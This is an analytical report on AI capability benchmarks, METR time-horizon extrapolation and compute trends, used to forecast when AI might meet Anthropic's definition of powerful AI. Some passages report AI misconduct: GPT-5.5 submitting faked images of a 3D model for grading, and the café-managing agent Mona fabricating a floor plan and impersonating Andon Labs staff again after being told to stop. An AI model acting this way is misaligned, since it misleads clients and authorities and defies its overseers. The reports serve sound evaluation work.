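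Models with similar scores on easier work can score very differently on harder work. Eight models scored between 44% and 55% on the previous version of the benchmark, but between 18% and 46% on FrontierCode 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 lost only nine points, while Kimi K3, a Chinese model, lost 27. The new tasks also require larger changes and are marked more strictly, so unstated requirements can't explain the whole drop.

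### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is the best test of whether anyone would pay for an AI's work. It uses 240 real projects from the freelancing website Upwork, in 23 fields that include architecture, video animation, audio production and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, input files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. Human graders compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

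新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that in the July results Fable 5 produced acceptable work on 16.1% of projects, compared with 8.3% for the runner-up, Opus 4.8. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, but Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the others. Fable 5's score is already out of date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, highlights Fable 5.2's large and important gain on the index.

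Part of the improvement came from better scaffolding. A second agent acted as a demanding client, checking the files against the brief and sending them back until it approved the work or the money ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the other models only $50, so the comparison is not quite fair. The projects were worth about $600 on average, so even $150 was cheap for work a client would accept.

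The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human graders with AI. The AI graders got the ranking roughly right, but overestimated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of its 3D model, which a grader could discover only by opening the model itself. That requires using specialist software, which is what current agents are worst at. This is good evidence against taking GDPval's 5% at face value, although GDPval's graders choose the better of two documents, which is easier than inspecting a 3D model.

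Epoch AI has tested models on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, using the standards it expects of employees. When one of its researchers tried to automate his own job in February 2026, AI failed every task. By October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported an average score of 65% for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out a month later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither they nor four other models met the employee standard.

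A system that scores 65% may save much less than two-thirds of an employee's work. If a research plan meets two-thirds of the requirements, someone still has to find out which third is missing, and for some tasks that takes nearly as long as writing the plan.

AA-Briefcase goes further and tests AI on a month's work in fields such as product management. The AI has to sort through thousands of disorganised files and balance people's conflicting demands. According to Wiblin, Fable 5 completed everything in a task only about 3% of the time. In a newer head-to-head ranking from November, Opus 5.5 has 1,800 points and Fable 5.2 has 1,785. On the usual Elo scale, this means judges would prefer Opus's work about 52% of the time. The ranking doesn't measure whether either would satisfy an employer. Franzen also notes that Fable meets the written requirements more often despite ranking slightly lower,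 so the judges must be rewarding something the requirements leave out.

### Running a business

In Vending-Bench 2, an AI gets $500 and a simulated vending machine, and its score is the money it has at the end. Wiblin reports that models used to finish with about $1,000 and that a year later they were making around $10,000. Without having measured it, the creators estimate that a good human player would make over $60,000. The best strategy is rather strange, since it involves bargaining suppliers down to almost nothing and selling only high-margin items such as family-sized bags of crisps. Some recent models have also scored lower because their training makes them less willing to use ruthless tactics. Even so, the models do have a real weakness, mainly that they don't stop to work out how to make the most money.

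The AI Village gives agents real-world projects, such as raising money for charity or organising an event. It has no human baseline or formal grade, so the agents can be judged only by their results. They have raised $2,000, attracted 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park, sold $200 of merchandise and recruited 39 participants for an experiment. A capable volunteer with a few free weekends could probably match most of these results. Earlier models completely lost track of what they were doing, while newer ones spend too much time planning.

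Andon Labs has gone furthest by putting AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager, Mona, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and manages the staff through the messaging app Slack. But it sometimes misses the deadline for ordering food, and it once bought 120 eggs even though the café can't cook them. It made up a floor plan and submitted it with an application for outdoor seating. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and after being told to stop, tried again under another employee's name.

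In its first two months, the café sold about $10,400 of food and drink while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. It spent about $2.50 for every dollar of sales, though some of that must have been start-up costs. The San Francisco shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, largely because of rent. Its manager, a Claude-based agent called Luna, handles daily operations fairly well but does almost no long-term planning.

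Most new cafés fail, so losing money doesn't distinguish Mona from human owners very well. Two businesses run for a few months are also too small a sample to estimate a success rate. The mistakes are more informative than the financial results, because a human manager who impersonated colleagues twice would probably lose the job even if the café were profitable.

### Is the gap closing?

| Test | Human baseline | Judged by | Newest result |
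|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 72% | Scripts | 82.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | A skilled person's 1.6 hours | Checkpoints | Almost no completions on the longest tasks |
| GDPval | A professional's answer | AI, originally people | Human's answer preferred under 5% of the time |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | None | Maintainers' criteria | 49.1% |
| Remote Labor Index | A freelancer's finished project | People | 16.1% in July, higher since |
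| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Standard for employees | Epoch AI's criteria | 65% in October; no model meets the standard |
| AA-Briefcase | None | Written requirements, head-to-head ranking | About 3% fully completed in July |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Over $60,000 (estimate) | Money at the end | About $10,000 |
| AI Village | None | What happened | $2,000 raised, 23 people at an event |
| Andon Labs café and shop | Competing businesses | Bank balance | Both losing money |

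AI systems perform near or above human level on precisely specified work, and worse as goals become vaguer and feedback slower. OSWorld 2.0 has clear checkpoints but is still very hard, so task length and hidden information also matter. Mowshowitz quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick's term for this uneven performance, "jagged AGI".

The obvious explanation is that developers can most easily train AI on work that can be checked automatically, as discussed in the first section. Whether this gap lasts depends on abilities that AI may still lack, which a later section covers.

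AI is certainly improving at messy work. In less than a year, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold and the vending-machine profits grew even faster. Wiblin describes the change as one from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". What nobody has measured well is whether AI is improving faster at messy work than at tidy work, and the answer can depend entirely on the arithmetic. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index cover almost the same months. If every answer that graders didn't prefer to the AI's counts as a success for the AI, the best scores rose from 40% to 95% on GDPval and from 2.5% to 16.1% on the index:

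| Measure of improvement | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 55 | 13.6 |
| Success rate multiplied by | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| Failure rate divided by | 12 | 1.2 |
| Odds of success multiplied by | 28 | 7.5 |

Messy work is catching up on the second measure but falling further behind on the other three. Which measure matters most depends on how the AI is used. An employer who can discard bad work might care most about the number of successes, while one who wants to leave the AI unsupervised should care about failures.

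The scales also have different upper limits. A perfect score means always beating a professional on GDPval and always satisfying a client on the index, while the money a vending machine can make has no obvious maximum. A better experiment would use one job and vary only how much of it people had specified. For example, Cognition's maintainers could write a complete specification for each of their tasks and see how much the scores rose. Repeating this with each new generation of models would show fairly directly whether the gap was shrinking.

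Until someone does that, claims that the gap is closing or widening are mostly guesses. It is safer to say that the gap is still large, and that scores on the messiest tasks are changing so fast that a result from six months ago is a poor guide to current performance.

### Why long jobs fail, and how correction helps

As the first section showed, small chances of a mistake compound over a long job. With 20 dependent steps, an agent that gets each one right 95% of the time finishes 36% of jobs, and one that is 99% reliable finishes 82%:

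$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36, \qquad 0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

But a good worker notices many mistakes and fixes them. If the chance of a mistake at each step is $e$, and the agent repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes before they do any damage, the chance of finishing $n$ steps is

$$P = \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

If an agent has a 5% chance of making a mistake at each step and repairs half of its mistakes, it finishes 60% of the 20-step jobs. If it repairs four out of five, it finishes 82%, the same as an agent that is 99% reliable at each step and repairs nothing. An agent can therefore get much better at long jobs by repairing more of its mistakes, even if it makes them just as often.

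Correcting mistakes matters even more for the weeks of work that Anthropic's definition describes. Over 1,000 dependent steps, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and corrects no mistakes will almost never finish. To finish 82% of the time, it must leave no more than about one mistake uncorrected in every 5,000 steps.

An agent can repair more mistakes when it discovers them early. In programming, a failed test often reveals a mistake within seconds. In the café, nothing on Mona's screen showed that the floor plan was wrong, and only someone who had seen the building could have known. An agent that learns at step 15 of a mistake at step 3 may also have to redo everything in between. Late discovery is one reason messy work is harder even when none of its steps is difficult.

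The critic agent used on the Remote Labor Index is a practical attempt to raise $r$, and the Center for AI Safety credits it with turning extra spending into better work. But the critic is also an AI, and the same project found that AI graders accept far too much work, so the critic may well miss the mistakes that the agent missed.

Extra effort without a good check can be wasted. Franzen reports that moving Fable 5.2 from its second-highest effort setting to its highest raised the average cost of a FrontierCode task to $44.70 and lowered the score. Repeating the same task has limits too. According to a METR rule of thumb that Wiblin passes on, when AI has a 50% success rate on a group of tasks, it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes a third and never completes the rest. Repetition can then raise the success rate to at most about 67%, and only if someone can tell which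 attempt worked. If each attempt instead had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time.

Some reports describe agents doing much better than these tests imply. An engineer at the software company Vercel told Anthropic that Fable 5.2 took a few days to finish projects that his team had spent weeks working on with other models. Anthropic chose this testimonial for the model's launch, and it leaves out how often someone had to step in. But the account is plausible, because there are many ways to catch mistakes in software and an experienced team knows what to ask for.

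I suggested earlier that a fair standard for the autonomy clause is a success rate well above half on tasks that would take a person several weeks. Agents may be approaching that standard on some well-specified software projects, but public results for general office work are far below it. Fable 5 satisfied clients on about one in six projects with a median length of a day and a half, and it almost never completed a full month's work. Even tripling those July scores would not satisfy the clause.

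### Operating equipment

The physical clause requires only that a system can control existing equipment through a digital connection, so the system doesn't need a body. In an automated laboratory, for example, machines follow a computer's instructions to measure liquids, move samples and read results. An AI that can write those instructions, interpret the results and decide what to run next is doing most of what the clause describes.

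OpenAI has worked with Ginkgo Bioworks on experiments in which a language model directed an automated laboratory. Anthropic's Project Fetch was about helping people program a robot. The laboratory experiments are closer to the definition, because a person who is working with an AI's help can notice that the robot has gone the wrong way and stop it, and doing that may be the hardest part of the job.

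The newest evidence on direct control comes from Anthropic, which Mowshowitz quotes as saying that Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling physical robots, even on tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. A video shows robots under its control solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture. Unscrewing a cap is a good test because the controller has to adjust to what it sees and can't just repeat a fixed movement. But the video doesn't show how many attempts failed, and a laboratory needs a robot that can repeat a task like this many times without failing.

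RoboDojo, a public benchmark, gives a fairer comparison. Each model controls a simulated two-armed robot using only camera images. Fable 5.2 beat the other general-purpose models that ran with the same software, and most systems built specially for controlling robots. The second result is more surprising because it suggests that general training is starting to replace specialised training in robotics, as it did in language. But simulated objects don't leak, jam or wear out. The comparison also lacks a human score, and a person using the same two arms might do far better.

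Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also reports that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch. This is evidence of engineering ability and is also useful for checking the first clause of the definition. It is only indirect evidence that the models can control physical tools, because designing a device and operating the machines that make it are separate skills.

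A language model can be too slow to control some tools directly. Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports an average wait of 232 seconds before the model began its answer at maximum effort. That delay hardly matters in an experiment that runs overnight, but it is far too long if a robot arm is about to knock over a rack of samples. Lower effort settings are faster, and developers can use a simpler program for quick reactions while the language model does the planning. The definition allows several systems to work together, so this arrangement should count.

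Much of the work around the equipment still needs people. Someone has to unpack deliveries, refill supplies, clean up spills, replace broken parts and carry samples between machines that aren't connected to each other. Mona can order coffee but relies on two baristas to make it. Depending on technicians may not disqualify an AI, since most senior scientists depend on them too and Anthropic's wording covers only equipment with a digital connection. A strict judge might still conclude that such an AI doesn't control a laboratory.

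On that reading, the equipment clause is probably the easiest of the four to meet, and present systems may already meet it in laboratories designed for automation. An independent group could settle the matter by giving an AI several unfamiliar instruments and a month of experiments to run, then counting how often a person had to intervene. A low count would also be some of the best evidence for the autonomy clause, because a month of laboratory work involves many mistakes that no script will catch.

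## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known trend in AI forecasting is the growth of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, it is easy to calculate when it will reach a month or a year, but harder to know what that date refers to.

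### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has a clear goal and can be checked automatically. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest in the collection METR used until November 2026 took more than 20 hours.

METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

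Next, an agent attempts every task several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers also look for attempts that passed by cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. If $t$ is the time a person needs, the agent's chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The other number, $\beta$, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve works with the logarithm of time, which means that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate:

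$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad t_{80\%} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, shows how far apart the two horizons can be. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour. Those figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6. On the same curve, the model would complete about a third of tasks that take a person 40 hours.

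The hours in a time horizon measure how long a person takes to do the task. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for 12 hours.

### The newest values

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, presents METR's latest results, which use a new set of tasks, many of them much longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's summary that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

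METR needed new tasks because the best models could complete almost all of the old ones. The previous version, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took a person eight hours or more. To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Without them, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve fitted to the results. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

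Some of METR's checks show how fragile the 12-hour figure was. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve slope more gently and moved the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR counted every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the horizon to just over seven hours. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine learning tasks at which Opus 4.6 was unusually good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

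The new tasks solve the ceiling problem, but Faisal reports that most of their human times are estimates. In the old set, METR found that about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but a shared tendency to guess too high or too low would not. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon measured as a 40-hour week could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

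Timing people on long tasks more thoroughly would be very expensive. To time three people on each of 30 month-long tasks, METR would have to pay for about 15,000 hours of work, or more than seven working years. The same number of year-long tasks would take 90 working years. Forecasters will therefore probably have to rely on estimated task lengths.

### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. The best models at the time, such as OpenAI's o3, had horizons of around 110 minutes.

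Later estimates confirmed the speed-up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR revised its set of tasks, which cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, from 165 days to 131, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. The choice of tasks therefore affects the trend as well as the level.

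A January 2026 forecast by Cotra, who works at METR, shows that the faster rate has been the better guide. She expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40. By March she already thought this too conservative. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reached roughly the top of her range, though on different tasks.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that the faster growth since 2024 has come from scaling up reinforcement learning, and that it will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, when this training takes up a sizable share of all computing spending. A company that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can use ten times more without much affecting its budget, but once the share reaches half, the amount can grow only about as fast as the company's total compute. November's figure, a doubling every 3.6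 months, does not show a slowdown, since it is equivalent to the tenfold yearly growth in the title. The argument is still plausible, and it is the main reason to keep the seven-month rate in the calculation.

Others think growth will be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. METR tested a version of this idea on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a definite date. Most of the fast period has happened since that test, but the newer figures don't show continuing acceleration either. From o3 in April 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon doubled about 2.7 times, or once every 3.6 months. From Opus 4.6 to Astra, it doubled about 1.7 times, or once every four months. The uncertainty is too wide for that difference to be evidence of a slowdown,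 but the pattern looks more like a single change of pace around 2024 than a rate that keeps rising.

The better argument for faster growth is theoretical. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so one could define an AI's horizon as the task length at which it starts to do worse than people. If its success rate falls no faster than theirs as tasks get longer, it never reaches that point and its horizon is infinite. An AI that can plan, keep notes and repair its mistakes as well as a person might need no new skill to go from a month's work to a year's. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* applies a measure of this kind and gets over 800,000 years. Its author rightly distrusts the trend. When the two success rates fall at nearly the same pace, a tiny change in slope can turn a horizon of days into one of millennia. But the logic is sound, because if AI ever matches people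 on tasks of every length, its horizon by this measure must at some point grow faster than any exponential.

A statistical analysis by Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, complicates both views. Fithian dropped the assumption that every tenfold increase in task length adds the same difficulty for an AI. He found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the apparent progress before 2025 may have come from models crossing this easy range, but that can't explain growth since o3, which was already past it.

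### Working out a date

If the current horizon is $h$, the target is $H$ and the doubling time is $D$, the wait is

$$t = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{H}{h}\right)$$

The horizon has to grow 10.4 times to get from 16 hours, the limit of METR's old tasks, to a working month of 167 hours. That is 3.4 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 10.4), which would take 14 months if each doubling takes four months and 24 months if each takes seven. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours from the same starting point takes seven doublings, or 28 months at the faster rate and 49 at the slower.

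The extrapolations in the table start from a task length of 16 hours in May 2026 or 40 hours in September 2026. The rows for 80% success assume the slope found for Opus 4.6.

| Start | Target | Success rate | Doublings | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | Working month | 50% | 3.4 | July 2027 | May 2028 |
| 16 hours | Working year | 50% | 7.0 | September 2028 | June 2030 |
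| 40 hours | Working month | 50% | 2.1 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| 40 hours | Working year | 50% | 5.6 | August 2028 | January 2030 |
| 40 hours | Working month | 80% | 5.4 | July 2028 | November 2029 |
| 40 hours | Working year | 80% | 9.0 | September 2029 | December 2031 |

An error in the starting point has little effect on the forecast dates. If Astra's true horizon is 20 hours instead of 40, every date moves later by one doubling time, which is four months on the fast trend. An error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the dates by about five months.

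The doubling time matters more, because the calculation multiplies it by the number of doublings still to come. ErnestScribbler's corrections to the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, which would move the date when AI can complete tasks that take a person a working year by about two months. Using the trend since 2019 instead of the trend since 2024 moves that date by 17 months. Better statistics can't settle which trend to use, because that depends on whether the causes of the recent speed-up will last.

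If doublings keep getting shorter, the forecast dates move earlier, though only modestly at first. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon then reaches a working year after 18 months instead of 23. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in early 2030.

The required success rate affects the forecast as much as the target task length does. With Opus 4.6's slope, a task must be ten times shorter for the success rate to rise from 50% to 80%. Requiring 80% instead of 50% therefore adds 3.3 doublings, or 13 months on the fast trend, and requiring 90% adds 21 months. These delays are uncertain because they depend on the slope, which METR measures poorly. Excluding failures on short tasks from the data gives a 50% horizon of nine hours and an 80% horizon of over two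 hours, which reduces the extra wait for 80% to about eight months.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to be similar, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If so, requiring more reliability delays the date when AI can complete tasks of a given length by a fixed number of doublings.

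### Do the tasks resemble real work?

Most objections to METR's trend are that the horizon would be shorter on other work. If it is shorter by a constant factor $k$ but grows equally fast, it reaches any given length $D \times \log_2 k$ later, where $D$ is the doubling time. This formula can be used to compare objections that otherwise sound equally damaging.

One complaint is that the people METR times are as new to the project as a freelancer or a new employee, so they take longer than someone who knows the code well. The test is fair because the AI is equally new to the project, but the result overstates what the AI could do for an experienced team. For engineering inside AI companies, Greenblatt halves METR's horizon, which reduces Astra's one-week horizon to about 20 hours and delays the forecast by one doubling, or four months.

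Another complaint is that the tasks are mostly about software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other benchmarks, including self-driving and computer use, with rougher data. METR found that horizons in other fields grew exponentially at similar rates but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A field with a horizon 100 times shorter would be 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years on the fast trend. That delay would be serious for Anthropic's forecast but fairly minor for someone who expects AGI in the 2050s.

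Nearly all of METR's older tasks also have an automatic check, which modern training needs. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result and not just whether it passes a test, which fits the results on messy work in the previous section. The November update adds some tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Still, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the first task, while a year ago every model was clearly below it. There are too few tasks of this kind to calculate a doubling time for judgement.

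In April 2026, Greenblatt found that AI's time horizons on large, easily checked software tasks are far longer than METR's figure. This makes sense if the agent can run the checks itself and fix its mistakes as it goes. METR's figure is therefore better understood as one point in a very wide range. For example, a company that wants to rewrite a large program and already has thorough tests may get months of work from an agent that can't do an afternoon of vaguely specified research.

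Naam (2026) raises the most worrying objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares extrapolated horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, he finds horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment) and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

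The gap is probably a little smaller than it looks. Naam's comparison figures are estimates of the horizons METR might have found, converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Some of the tasks employees assign may also be impossible, and each impossible task sharply lowers the 80% horizon. If success rates at OpenAI fall with task length as they did for Opus 4.6, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of nearly three hours. Astra's 40 hours is about 15 times that, a gap of four doublings, or 16 months.

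But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated horizons did. If that continues, adding a fixed delay to the extrapolations won't correct them, because the horizon on real work will fall further behind every month. Four months is a short period, and employees may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, another year of this data would do more to settle the argument than any reanalysis of METR's tasks.

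The fast trend is also based on a short record of less than three years and a few dozen models, which the table extends by up to three more years. That record covers only one way of improving AI, which is scaling up reinforcement learning and the computing power behind it. A trend can stay very regular until its cause runs out, without any earlier sign of when that will happen.

### From a task length to powerful AI

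Of the four properties in Anthropic's 2025 definition, the time horizon is mainly relevant to the ability to work alone for days or weeks. A reasonable standard for that ability is an 80% success rate on month-long tasks. If the fast trend continues, the best models would meet this standard on software tasks like METR's in July 2028, about six months after Anthropic's longer window closes at the end of 2027. With the steeper slope from METR's check, they would meet it in about February 2028. If a 50% success rate were enough, the date would be May 2027, well inside the window.

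AI's growing role in AI research could bring these dates forward. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. If the doubling time fell to two months, AI would reach 80% success on a month's work in about August 2027. METR's horizon data don't yet show doublings that short.

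The dates for general office work are much less certain, and they are at least a year later on Naam's figures. The trend therefore doesn't rule out powerful AI in 2027, but doesn't make it the most likely outcome. For that forecast to come true, task length must double faster, and AI's skill at checkable tasks must carry over to messy ones better than it has so far.

A time horizon also can't measure the intellect that Anthropic's definition requires. METR's scale is based on how long humans take to complete a task, and there is no such time for the open problems in mathematics that AI solved in 2026. Even a horizon of a year would not show that an AI can choose a good research question, because the AI could reach that horizon through very long projects in which every step has a test.

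A stall in the trend would be more informative than its continuation. If the best models still had a time horizon of about a week in late 2027, on tasks that developers can check and therefore train on, it would be hard to believe that they were close to working alone for weeks in laboratories and offices. If the horizon had reached a month by then, the harder question of whether they could do that kind of work would remain open.

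## Forecasting compute, chips, power and money

Amodei's main argument for an early date is that companies have increased the inputs to AI exponentially and ability has followed, so a few more years of the same should produce powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that AI systems get predictably better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill as developers add compute and training tasks. His June 2026 essay cites over a decade of evidence for this. Four years earlier, he notes, models could hardly write a sensible line of code, and they now write most of the code at the leading AI developers.

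That conclusion also assumes that the inputs companies can reach in a few years are enough for powerful AI. Scaling laws don't show this, because they predict how well a model guesses the next token. Someone could accept every trend in this section and still not expect powerful AI until 2040.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) expresses the missing step as an equation:

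$$Y = F(AC)$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms and $Y$ is the time horizon. The product $AC$ is called effective compute. The paper assumes almost nothing about $F$, the function that turns effective compute into ability, because nobody knows its form. The AI Futures Project gets a date by choosing the time horizon that an automated programmer would need, then estimating the effective compute required to reach that horizon. This method is sensible, but the date depends heavily on the choice of horizon, which is a judgement.

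### How fast the inputs are growing

The research group Epoch AI publishes the most complete figures. The table combines growth rates from its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, with an estimate of the world's stock of AI chips from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train the leading language models | 5× | 5 months |
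| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 7 months |
| Total computing power of the world's AI chips | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 21 months |

The first row is roughly the product of the second and the last (3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2). Measured in doublings, about three-quarters of the growth in training compute has therefore come from spending more money and a quarter from better chips, so the trend depends on investment at least as much as on engineering.

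Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure because companies keep their training methods secret, but prices provide indirect evidence. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Chips account for about 1.5 times of that, so even at the slowest rate, smaller models, better software and price cuts together account for a sixfold fall each year. Sixfold is probably too high an estimate for training efficiency, because developers can teach a small model to imitate a large one, which makes the ability cheaper to run without making the large one cheaper to train. Falling prices are therefore better evidence that powerful AI would spread quickly than that it will arrive soon.

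### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to measure the other side of the equation. It combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model, using a statistical method from educational testing. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and benchmark $j$ has difficulty $b_j$, the model's expected score is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $a_j$ sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The method estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link those tests. The index therefore stays useful after individual benchmarks become too easy.

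The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to the data site Globaia, GPT-4 scored 122 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026.

Progress on the index clearly sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, had accelerated. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (those trained to write out long chains of thought) and one for other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. The ECI record has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

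The fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not trained models for those conditions. The data from before reasoning models also cover only about a year, so the test could have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and progress on messy work may not have sped up as much.

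Training compute grew 5× a year both before and after 2024, but a tenfold increase in compute went with a gain of about 9 ECI points before 2024 and about 20 after, because developers found a better way to use it. Anyone who extrapolated from compute alone in 2023 would have underestimated today's capabilities. A similar change in either direction could make today's forecasts too low or too high.

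The forecast also depends heavily on which index score corresponds to powerful AI, and nobody has a good argument for any particular score. Suppose the record continues to rise by 14 points a year from 174. Powerful AI then arrives in about April 2027 if it corresponds to a score of 180, in autumn 2028 if the score is 200, and in late 2030 if it is 230.

### The Mythos jump

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. When it announced Claude Mythos in spring 2026, the model's score was about three months ahead of the company's previous trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell whether a faster trend had begun.

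Wiblin attributes the jump to a larger pretraining run, which came earlier than past trends would have predicted. Companies do such a run only every year or two, when they have enough new chips and memory, and improve their existing model in between. Progress should therefore be gradual between runs and jump with each new one, so a forecaster who measures the rate of progress just after a jump will overestimate the long-term trend.

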